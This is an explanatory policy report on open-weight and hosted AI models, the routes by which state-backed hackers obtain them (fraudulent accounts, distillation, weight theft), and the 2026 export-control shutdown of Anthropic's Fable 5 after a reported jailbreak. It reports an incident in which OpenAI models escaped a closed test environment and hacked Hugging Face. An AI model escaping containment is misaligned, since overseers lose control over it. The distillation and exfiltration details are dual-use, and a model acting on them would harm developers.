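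Users of open-weight models often depend on Chinese companies instead of American ones. In 2025 researchers in the United Arab Emirates built a reasoning model, K2 Think, on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore's national AI programme used Qwen for a version of Sea-LION, its model for South-East Asian languages. Even American developers use Chinese models, as Thinking Machines did for Inkling. Some American alternatives, such as GPT OSS, are popular, but the best American open-weight model trails the best Chinese one.

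This dependence is milder than dependence on a hosted service. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, its users would keep Kimi K3.1 Pro but get no newer versions, and they would gradually fall behind.

Developers that release open weights may later stop. Meta released its first closed model in April 2026, after many companies had built on its Llama models, and has only partly returned to open weights since. Bostrom argued more generally that if a developer can reverse its openness, outsiders cannot rely on it to share what it builds later. China's government, which has drafted its own controls, could also require Chinese developers to stop releasing open weights.

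Chinese models may weaken America's control over the industry. According to AI Central, Z.ai trained GLM-5, a model with 744 billion weights, entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. If others can do the same, developers will have a source of chips that the US government doesn't control. Customers who can choose between American hosted models and Chinese open-weight models are also less exposed to either government than customers with only one option, even if a few companies make all of these models.

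### Are a few companies easier to oversee?

Concentration also has advantages. A regulator can inspect three companies, require them to keep records and order them to withdraw a dangerous model, but it cannot supervise everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model. Fewer companies can also coordinate more easily. An agreement to slow down would involve three pairs of rivals if there were three developers, and 4,950 if there were a hundred. For this reason, Bostrom thought a catastrophe might be easier to prevent if fewer groups had advanced AI at first.

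But this kind of oversight works only if the companies are honest and the government uses its power well. Outsiders can't always check a company's claims, as the case of GPT-5.5's safeguards showed. Davidson and colleagues warn that if one developer were far ahead of the others, there might be no outside auditor with the expertise to check its models for hidden loyalties.

The government may also misuse its position. The administration that reviewed GPT-5.6 before its release had illegally punished Anthropic for speaking out, according to Judge Lin's ruling. American courts and voters can try to restrain it, but foreign customers of the same three companies have much less influence over Washington. This gives their governments a reason to want weights they can run themselves, even if the model is somewhat worse.

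## How state-backed hackers obtain capable models

A state-backed hacker can get a capable model in five ways: using a hosted model under a false identity, downloading open weights, using a model from a company in their own country, stealing a closed model's weights, or relying on a government that trains its own. A hosted account is the cheapest way to reach the newest models, but the developer can monitor what the hacker does. The other four routes take more money, hardware or time, and outsiders can see much less of the hacker's activity.

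### Who the hackers are

Military and intelligence units, such as Unit 26165 of Russian military intelligence (which security companies call APT28), are part of the state itself. They have salaried staff and can wait years for a result. Some also bring in money. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, enough to cover more than 40 years' rent on a hundred servers that can run Kimi K3. A unit with that much money is limited by its access to chips and skilled staff, not by rental prices.

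Contractors hack for a fee. In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged eight employees of i-Soon, a Chinese company, and said the company had billed government agencies $10,000 to $75,000 for each mailbox it broke into. The fees for one to three mailboxes would pay for a month on a server running Kimi K3. But a contractor has to recover its costs, so it can't spend years on a target that nobody has ordered.

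Tolerated criminals make their money from ransoms and fraud, and their government leaves them alone, sometimes in return for favours. Britain's National Crime Agency said in 2024 that Russian intelligence had tasked one such gang, Evil Corp, with cyberattacks and espionage against NATO members. These criminals can be rich, but they need income quickly and seldom own data centres.

Developers often test their models without stating which of these attackers they have in mind. Zhang proposes that they specify six attributes in advance, including the attacker's money, infrastructure and time horizon. These attributes also affect how an attacker obtains a model. A unit that can wait a year might try to steal weights, while a gang that needs money this month is more likely to use someone else's account.

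### Hosted access under a false identity

This route requires an account that hides where the user is and who pays. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but resellers do, and a hacker who buys from one doesn't have to deal with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one reseller's network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, replaced each account that Anthropic banned, and mixed requests from different customers.

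A state-backed hacker gets the newest public model on the day it comes out, with its safeguards in place. To get a version with fewer restrictions, they would also have to deceive the developer's vetting staff or take over a vetted user's account.

Identity checks, monitoring and bans can block this route, but none does so reliably. Helen Toner (2026), of the research centre CSET, told a Senate committee that American developers have had "mixed success" against misuse and must weigh preventing it against keeping access easy for other customers.

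Public evidence is strongest for this route. Anthropic attributed the September 2025 espionage campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and later connected other Claude users to Russia's Midnight Blizzard. But this is the only kind of use that developers can look for in their own records, so the number of known cases doesn't show that state-backed hackers prefer this route.

An intelligence service also risks revealing its targets and methods each time it uses a foreign company's model, because the company may keep the prompts and pass them to its own government. A careful service would probably keep its most sensitive work on its own machines.

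### Downloading open weights

A hacker who downloads an open-weight model needs hardware or a cloud host to run it. According to AISI's July figures, open-weight models trail closed ones by about three months in general ability and four to seven months in hacking. But no developer sees the hacker's prompts, and the hacker can fine-tune the model on records of past operations, which no intelligence service would want to send abroad.

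Once a model's weights are public, almost nothing can stop state-backed hackers from obtaining them. Developers can withhold the weights and governments can try to ban their release, but Nathan Lambert doubts that bans would work for long because so many groups around the world can now train good models.

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team found a rare public example of hackers using an open-weight model. Malware sent to Ukrainian officials used Alibaba's Qwen to write its commands, instead of carrying them in its own code. The team linked the malware to APT28 with moderate confidence. The hackers used a copy of Qwen hosted through Hugging Face, so the hosting provider could have cut off their access. If they had run Qwen on their own server, investigators might never have learned which model they used.

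### Using a domestic model built partly by distillation

Chinese hackers can also get models from companies in their own country. A Chinese developer could give an agency a model before its public release, or a version that does not refuse requests, and would have little reason to warn foreign victims. Chinese law has required organisations to support intelligence work since 2017. Russia also has AI companies, but their models are weaker, and Iran and North Korea have no comparable industry.

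American developers and officials say that Chinese companies built these models partly by distilling American ones. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three companies of distilling Claude. Anthropic saw companies collect Claude's answers and use Claude to produce practice tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Companies also used Claude to grade another model's attempts.

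| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the company sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and answers on political subjects that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Agent skills, coding, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding by agents and the use of tools |

The companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, averaging roughly 700 exchanges each, no more than a busy programmer might need. Anthropic therefore looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and thousands of near-identical prompts. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic published totals and descriptions but not the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attributions.

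OpenAI made similar allegations in a letter to lawmakers the same month, according to Newsday. On 23 April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). In July, Kratsios named Moonshot and said it had built an internal platform for distillation, Uren reported.

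The most detailed government accusation came in September, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to Anthropic's list. They said the six companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of their strategy. They wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this, a much weaker charge than saying it ordered the campaigns.

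China's government denies all these accusations. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said that the Americans had no evidence, that Chinese models appeared too soon after American ones for the accusation to make sense, and that many American companies distil Chinese models. The foreign ministry dismissed the September advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). In 2025, DeepSeek responded to an earlier version of the accusation in material published with its *Nature* paper on R1. It said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's output, but that web pages it had collected contained some.

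The ministry is right that American companies distil too, as Thinking Machines did with Kimi K2.5. But Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, and Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that Thinking Machines had a legal way to distil it. Anthropic's complaint is about false accounts and broken terms of use. The ministry's argument about timing is weaker, because when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

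Commentators disagree about how much distillation explains the quality of Chinese models. Lambert thinks it contributed to Kimi K3 "at most to a relatively small degree". He gives more credit to Moonshot's researchers and to the fact that catching up takes fewer resources than inventing the next method. Dean Ball also doubted that distillation could explain K3, which he found about as good at long coding tasks as the best public models of early 2026. His doubts carry some weight because he works for OpenAI, one of the accusers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, argues that distillation clearly contributed but was nowhere near the whole explanation.

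The quantities support the middle position. If Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, the company collected about 6.8 billion tokens. It had trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, over 2,000 times as many. Claude's answers can't have supplied most of a Kimi model's knowledge, but they could have helped considerably in the last stages of training, when developers use far less data and choose it carefully. Moonshot may also have collected more, since Anthropic counted only the exchanges it detected with its own models.

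American safeguards against distillation seem to have delayed Z.ai without stopping it, which is evidence that distillation matters to a developer's schedule. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion weights, in November 2026. It missed that date partly because the safeguards had become more effective, according to an anonymous source quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights and, by the company's own account, performs as well as models three or four times that size.

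Distillation may also transfer hacking skills less well than other skills. Mowshowitz mentions a theory that Kimi K3 was relatively weak at hacking because Claude refuses most hacking requests, which leaves few answers to train on. The government tests, in which K3 completed no browser attacks, fit that theory. But Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks a few weeks later, so if refusals did hold Chinese models back, they did so only briefly.

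Developers try to block distillation by checking users' identities more strictly and sharing signs of distillation with one another. Anthropic is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for customers. Chip controls also make distillation harder, because the distiller still needs chips to train a model on the answers.

None of the accusations shows that state-backed hackers use the resulting models. Chinese agencies very likely do, but a Chinese company that noticed this probably wouldn't report it publicly.

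### Stealing the weights

Theft is the only way a hacker could get a closed model without its external safeguards, and the stolen model might be one the developer hasn't released. The thief needs a way into the systems of the developer or a company that hosts the model, and then needs servers to run it.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, sets out the best-known scale for judging defences. Each of the scale's five security levels (SL1 to SL5) should stop an attacker with roughly the resources shown.

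| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state hacking agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
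| SL5 | One of the most capable states, on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A contractor such as i-Soon might work at the scale of SL3 or SL4. A large intelligence service that badly wanted a model could use SL5 resources to get it. RAND wrote that protection at SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

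When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures should stop organised criminals and most insiders but did not cover states targeting the company specifically. This level of protection is roughly SL3. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's judgement and gave SL5 as an example of a standard that one company may be unable to meet alone. President Trump has since issued a national security memorandum directing the military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from theft by foreign adversaries, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

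One of Anthropic's measures is to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. A chat takes up a few kilobytes, but the weights of a large model can exceed a terabyte, so the limit mainly slows down copying the weights. A file the size of Kimi K3's would take about four hours to copy at 100 megabytes a second and more than 17 days at one megabyte a second, which gives the security team much more time to notice. The limit is less effective against an employee who can change it.

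An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed what an attacker might do from the inside. Uren reported that during a security test, some of OpenAI's own models escaped a closed environment by breaking through the company's infrastructure, and then hacked Hugging Face. The models started inside the company's systems, as a bribed employee would, and got past a barrier that OpenAI had expected to hold, though the incident doesn't show that anyone could have taken OpenAI's weights. RAND assumed human attackers in 2024, but a team of ten with capable AI agents can now do work that would have taken many more people then.

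The best-documented thefts were of technical information rather than a frontier model's weights. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum in early 2023 and copied details of its technology, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking documents about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China. Yusuf Mahmood told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese companies and state-backed operatives were becoming more aggressive, and that further escalation would involve substantial support from China's security services. A security service that stole weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer might not know about it.

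Stolen weights lose value quickly while other developers keep releasing open-weight models. If an open-weight model matches the stolen one within four months, the theft gives the thief a lead of at most four months, and the thief gets no later versions. A state might still find the theft worthwhile before a war or for a single important operation.

### Training a model at home

A government can also train a model itself or have a company do so in secret. No outsider could then refuse it access, monitor its use or withdraw the model. The government would need chips, data and researchers who know how to train large models.

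The computing cost of an older model is modest by a state's standards. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each token and each weight the model uses to process it. Kimi K2, from July 2025, used 32 billion weights per token and learned from 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so the whole run would take roughly 2 million chip-hours, or $10 million at $5 per chip-hour. A state agency with a hundred eight-chip servers could finish the run in three and a half months. Kimi K3 uses more than three times as many weights per token, so training it on the same amount of text would cost more than three times as much.

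These figures cover one successful training run. They leave out failed experiments, data collection and the practice environments for agents, which a hacking agency couldn't easily build for itself. Even well-funded companies often start from another developer's weights. The Russian bank T-Bank, for instance, built its T-Pro model on Qwen.

China is the exception because its companies already train models close to the frontier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July 2026 that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given only to the Chinese military and the Ministry of State Security. He offered no evidence that such a model exists, and outsiders would struggle to find any. Amodei thinks chip controls are the best way to keep such a model weaker than American ones. Russia, Iran and North Korea are short of chips and experienced researchers, so a model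 they trained themselves would probably be worse than one they downloaded.

### If no one published any more weights

| Route | Delay behind the best public models | Main obstacle | Public evidence of state-backed use | If publication stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access under a false identity | None, but safeguards apply | Identity checks and monitoring | Several campaigns reported by developers | Survives |
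| Downloaded open weights | About 3 months in general, 4–7 in hacking | Hardware | Malware that queried Qwen | Old copies remain usable but fall behind |
| Domestic model, partly distilled | Similar in China, perhaps shorter before release | Defences against distillation; chips | Detailed accusations of distillation, little about hackers | Survives where companies keep training |
| Stolen weights | None, or ahead of public models | The developer's security | Thefts of other AI secrets | Survives and becomes more valuable |
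| Model trained at home | Short in China, long elsewhere | Chips and researchers | Little | Survives, but with no newer weights to build on |

Four of the five routes would stay open, and existing downloads would lose value only gradually. If nobody published anything better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, a hacker who kept a copy would go from about three months behind in December 2026 to about 15 months behind a year later. The model could still break into small, poorly defended networks.

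Chinese agencies would lose the least, because Chinese companies could keep training models and supply them privately. Iranian and North Korean units would lose more, and so would contractors and criminals in countries without a strong AI industry. They would have to use ageing copies or buy hosted access from resellers, where the developer would have some chance of noticing them.

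## How US export law treats hosted and published models

In June 2026 the US government used export law to take two of Anthropic's hosted models offline around the world in one evening. It could not have done the same to an open-weight model, because export rules exempt published information and no order can recall copies already downloaded. The government lifted the order after 18 days without settling whether it had the power to issue it.

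### What counts as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets out the details in the Export Administration Regulations. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, such as the design of an advanced chip.

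An export can take place inside the United States. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to an engineer from India on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. The rule applies to people who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, and it requires a "release", meaning that the person gets the technology.

BIS usually publishes its controls in advance, but it can also privately send one company an "is informed" letter, which requires a licence for a particular export and takes effect immediately. Commerce has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

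US export regulations don't cover published information, which includes software that anyone can obtain and pass on. This exemption lets Amazon and Meta post model weights on a public website without getting a licence for each foreign person who downloads them.

### The Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration made the first attempt to control model weights in January 2025, a week before it left office. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold was high. A model that uses 104 billion weights per token, as Kimi K3 does, would reach it only after training on about 160 trillion tokens:

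10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴

Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on about a tenth as many.

The rule excluded published weights, however much computation went into training them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that this left most open-source development outside the controls. BIS reasoned that open-weight models were still weaker than the best closed ones and that, for the time being, their benefits outweighed their risks. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the strongest open-weight one, since there was little point in restricting an ability that anyone could download. A Chinese developer could therefore have loosened the American controls by publishing a model stronger than any existing open-weight one.

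The rule never had any effect. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not formally repeal the rule until 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which mainly concerns chips. When Commerce decided to act against Anthropic in June 2026, it had already abandoned the only rule that expressly covered model weights.

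### How two models went offline in one evening

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strict cybersecurity filters, while Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went to a few Glasswing partners. According to a source close to Anthropic cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

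On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's filters. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers of computing power. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. According to the Anthropic source, at 1 p.m. on 12 June the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models. Anthropic didn't, and a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

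The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg obtained the text, which threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The first is Commerce's power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that allows such a letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

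The order allowed Americans to keep using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners in the US, such as a French student in Boston. Even a good nationality check would have left the company at legal risk. If 100 million users were foreign and the check wrongly cleared one in a thousand, 100,000 people would still have had unlawful access. The law firm Steptoe noted that the alternative was to obtain licences covering all the foreign nationals affected. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

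The order also cut off people working to make the models safer. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while testing them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Three days after the order, Rozenshtein warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that a ban on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Graylin and Rosenwasser went further in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (2026), writing that such a ban shuts out most engineers at American labs. That is probably an exaggeration. They cite labs where up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born, but many of those people will be citizens or permanent residents, whom the order didn't affect.

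### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons. He said a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, which he described as making a cyber weapon operable. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the control when Amodei refused. Other officials called the order a last resort after hours of talks. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and had dismissed the finding as isolated.

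Officials also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, according to a Semafor report cited in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026). Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

The government restricted only Anthropic because, one official said, no other model on the market was as capable as Mythos. Anthropic had encouraged that view by calling Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, and the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus said the company had written the government's legal case itself, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026).

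Anthropic objected the same evening in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the letter gave no details of the threat and that officials had described only one narrow jailbreak, and only orally. The jailbreak amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a codebase and fix its flaws, and it had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic doubted that any developer could make a model impossible to jailbreak. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a new frontier model.

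Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She thought the government's response was out of proportion because the researchers had asked the questions that defenders normally ask.

Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do this too, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

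If Amazon's report was all the government had, these tests are strong evidence against the order, because anyone cut off from Fable 5 could get the same ability by downloading Kimi K2.7 for free. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they cover only what Amazon's researchers tried. Officials had less than a day to judge whether the same technique might unlock more abilities in a model that Anthropic itself described as better than any other at exploiting software. That was a fair reason to ask for a pause while someone checked, but a weaker one for a worldwide ban on foreign users. Officials have offered no public evidence of a wider jailbreak.

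### Approved partners, and the terms of return

Commerce relaxed the order on 26 June. Anthropic could again give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to Lutnick's letter, including their foreign employees. These were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use the model. Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

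On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. OpenAI had received no export order but limited the release at the government's request. Anthropic's shutdown two weeks earlier gave it good reason to agree.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. When the filter blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, so the filter may have made little difference to someone looking for them.

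Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them. It would report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. Some of this continued work Anthropic was already doing, and it is unclear which promises Commerce required. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said publicly that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, an explanation from which another developer could learn little about how to avoid a similar order.

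### Is using a hosted model an export?

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes between controls on a model's weights, on its dangerous outputs and on access to the running model. The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on the weights alone would have affected only the company's foreign employees.

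An individual answer might also count as technology, for example if it explained how to build an export-controlled hacking tool. Anthropic would clearly be releasing that answer to whoever reads it. But the June letter named the two models and did not identify any type of answer, or any controlled item that the models' answers would help to build.

To bar every foreign user, Commerce therefore had to treat access as an export. Its earlier positions make this difficult. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS said that using software on someone else's server is not an export if the user doesn't receive the technology or source code. In 2016 it added that potential access to technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown took the bill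 as a sign that BIS doesn't already have this power.

Commerce's best counterargument is probably that distillation gradually gives part of the technology to a rival that has access to the model and collects enough answers. Anthropic's own complaints about Chinese companies support this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with a comparison to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations don't treat giving that program to a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export.

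The comparison works well for a customer who asks a few hundred questions. It is less convincing for a network of thousands of fake accounts set up to copy the model, but even that would justify restricting only the network, not everyone who isn't a US citizen or permanent resident.

The order's worldwide reach is a separate problem, because the regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, but the order applied equally to Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown thought the models' hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person on that ground. Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter became public, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face and that the order had a better legal basis than the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain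 risk.

### Who can review such an order

Commerce can send an "is informed" letter without public notice, a hearing or published criteria. The 2018 Act also exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on judicial review, so a company that sues has to show that Commerce exceeded the Act or violated the Constitution.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June after its Canadian developers, who work from Canada, lost access to Fable 5. It argued that the order exceeded the export statute and the president's emergency economic powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left little for an injunction to stop. The order had lasted 18 days, and even one that short can do a lot of damage to a business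 before a court can consider it.

On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence Commerce had of a military intelligence risk, and whether it had followed the consultation process the Act requires for controls on emerging technologies. They also asked whether Commerce had tested other models, including open-weight ones, against the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access.

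Anthropic wants Congress to pass a law that lets the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts. Amodei had called for safeguards against political favouritism days before the order. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government uses blunt tools because it has neither a standard way to assess a model nor milder remedies when it finds a problem.

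Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could at least publish the technical thresholds that concern it, using a temporary category of the control list. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, but a scale written by companies would not bind the Commerce Department. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's finding would score very low on added ability.

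### Are model weights speech?

A ban on publishing weights would raise a different legal question, because the First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to forbid speech in advance. The closest precedent is from the 1990s, when the State Department treated encryption software as a weapon. The department denied Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, permission to share an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it, and he sued. A federal district court held that both the paper and the source code were protected speech, as Lawfare recounts.

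Source code is easier to defend as speech than model weights are. Programmers write code in a language other programmers can read, and they use it to explain ideas to each other. Nobody writes the weights or can read them to learn what they express, so on this view a weights file is more functional than expressive.

Another article in Lawfare argues the opposite, that language models have a strong claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of human expression, made from expressive material. If courts agreed, the government would have to show that a restriction served a compelling purpose and went no further than necessary. Preventing serious cyberattacks would probably count as a compelling purpose, but it would be harder to show that a ban was necessary if a foreign developer had already published a similar model.

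Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a position between these two, accepting that weights and outputs may have some constitutional protection but denying that this rules out safety laws in general. Courts have reached similar results with ordinary code. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. Copies of the program remained easy to find despite the order.

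Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but recommends that any licensing system for weights include First Amendment protections. In cases about films and books, such protections have included a short deadline for the government's decision and a prompt hearing in court, neither of which Anthropic had in June 2026.

### What the law can't do about published weights

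Export law gives the government much more power over hosted models than over published ones.

| Model | What US export law can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted by an American developer | Require a licence for foreign users at once | A court may rule that access is not an export |
| American weights, not yet published | Restrict transfers to foreign persons, including staff | A ban on publication would face a First Amendment challenge |
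| American weights, published | Nothing under the current exemption | Existing copies would survive a change in the rules |
| Foreign weights, published | Nothing under the current exemption | The developer is also outside the United States |

*Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic might also have claimed the exemption for published software, because so many people used Fable 5. That argument looks weak, since the public could use the model but nobody outside Anthropic could obtain a copy. A developer that keeps control of its weights can still receive an order, because the exemption protects only developers that have given up that control.

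The Commerce Department could narrow the exemption, but the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so. Its voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release reportedly leaves out American open-weight models (Hess 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

The difference was clear while Fable 5 was offline. On 13 June, the day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it, and advertised that customers could run it on their own hardware in any country. The next day, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. In Japan, Sakana AI promoted its Fugu Ultra model as free of export-control risk.

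Graylin and Rosenwasser present all three as responses to the order, which is probably right about the advertising. The models must have been nearly ready before the order, because nobody trains and releases a model in two days. GLM-5.2 was a poor substitute for Mythos 5. In the July government tests, it got less than half as far through a simulated network attack as the strongest American models. For 18 days, foreign security teams could not use the best tool for finding flaws, while anyone, including an attacker, could download a weaker one.

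Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only if they target the right chokepoints. The most obvious is the supply of advanced chips.

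## Controls on chips, cloud computing and Chinese models

When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, the US government could not withdraw them. Officials considered measures against the model's American users and against Chinese developers, but none of these would stop a foreign hacker from running a copy. Chip controls do more because they limit the size of the models a country can train and the number of copies it can run, but a hacking agency needs few chips. China's government has the most direct power over the leading open-weight developers, and it published its own draft export controls in October 2026.

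### Proposed responses to Kimi K3

US officials considered banning American companies from using the model, putting Chinese developers on a trade blacklist called the Entity List, and imposing financial sanctions.

A ban on use would apply to companies in the United States that run Kimi K3 on their own servers or offer it to cloud customers. In 2024, the Commerce Department similarly barred the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the country or updating copies already there. Antivirus software soon loses its value without updates, but a copy of Kimi K3 would work as well after a ban as before. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a government could implement a ban on open-weight models. Large companies would probably obey one because they have auditors and a lot to lose. Individuals with a copy on a rented server would be much harder to find.

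Such a ban would not affect hackers in Moscow or Pyongyang, but it might still make sense if the worry is hidden flaws in Chinese models or dependence on Chinese suppliers. It would hurt American developers that build on Chinese models, as Thinking Machines did, because they would have to switch to somewhat weaker American ones.

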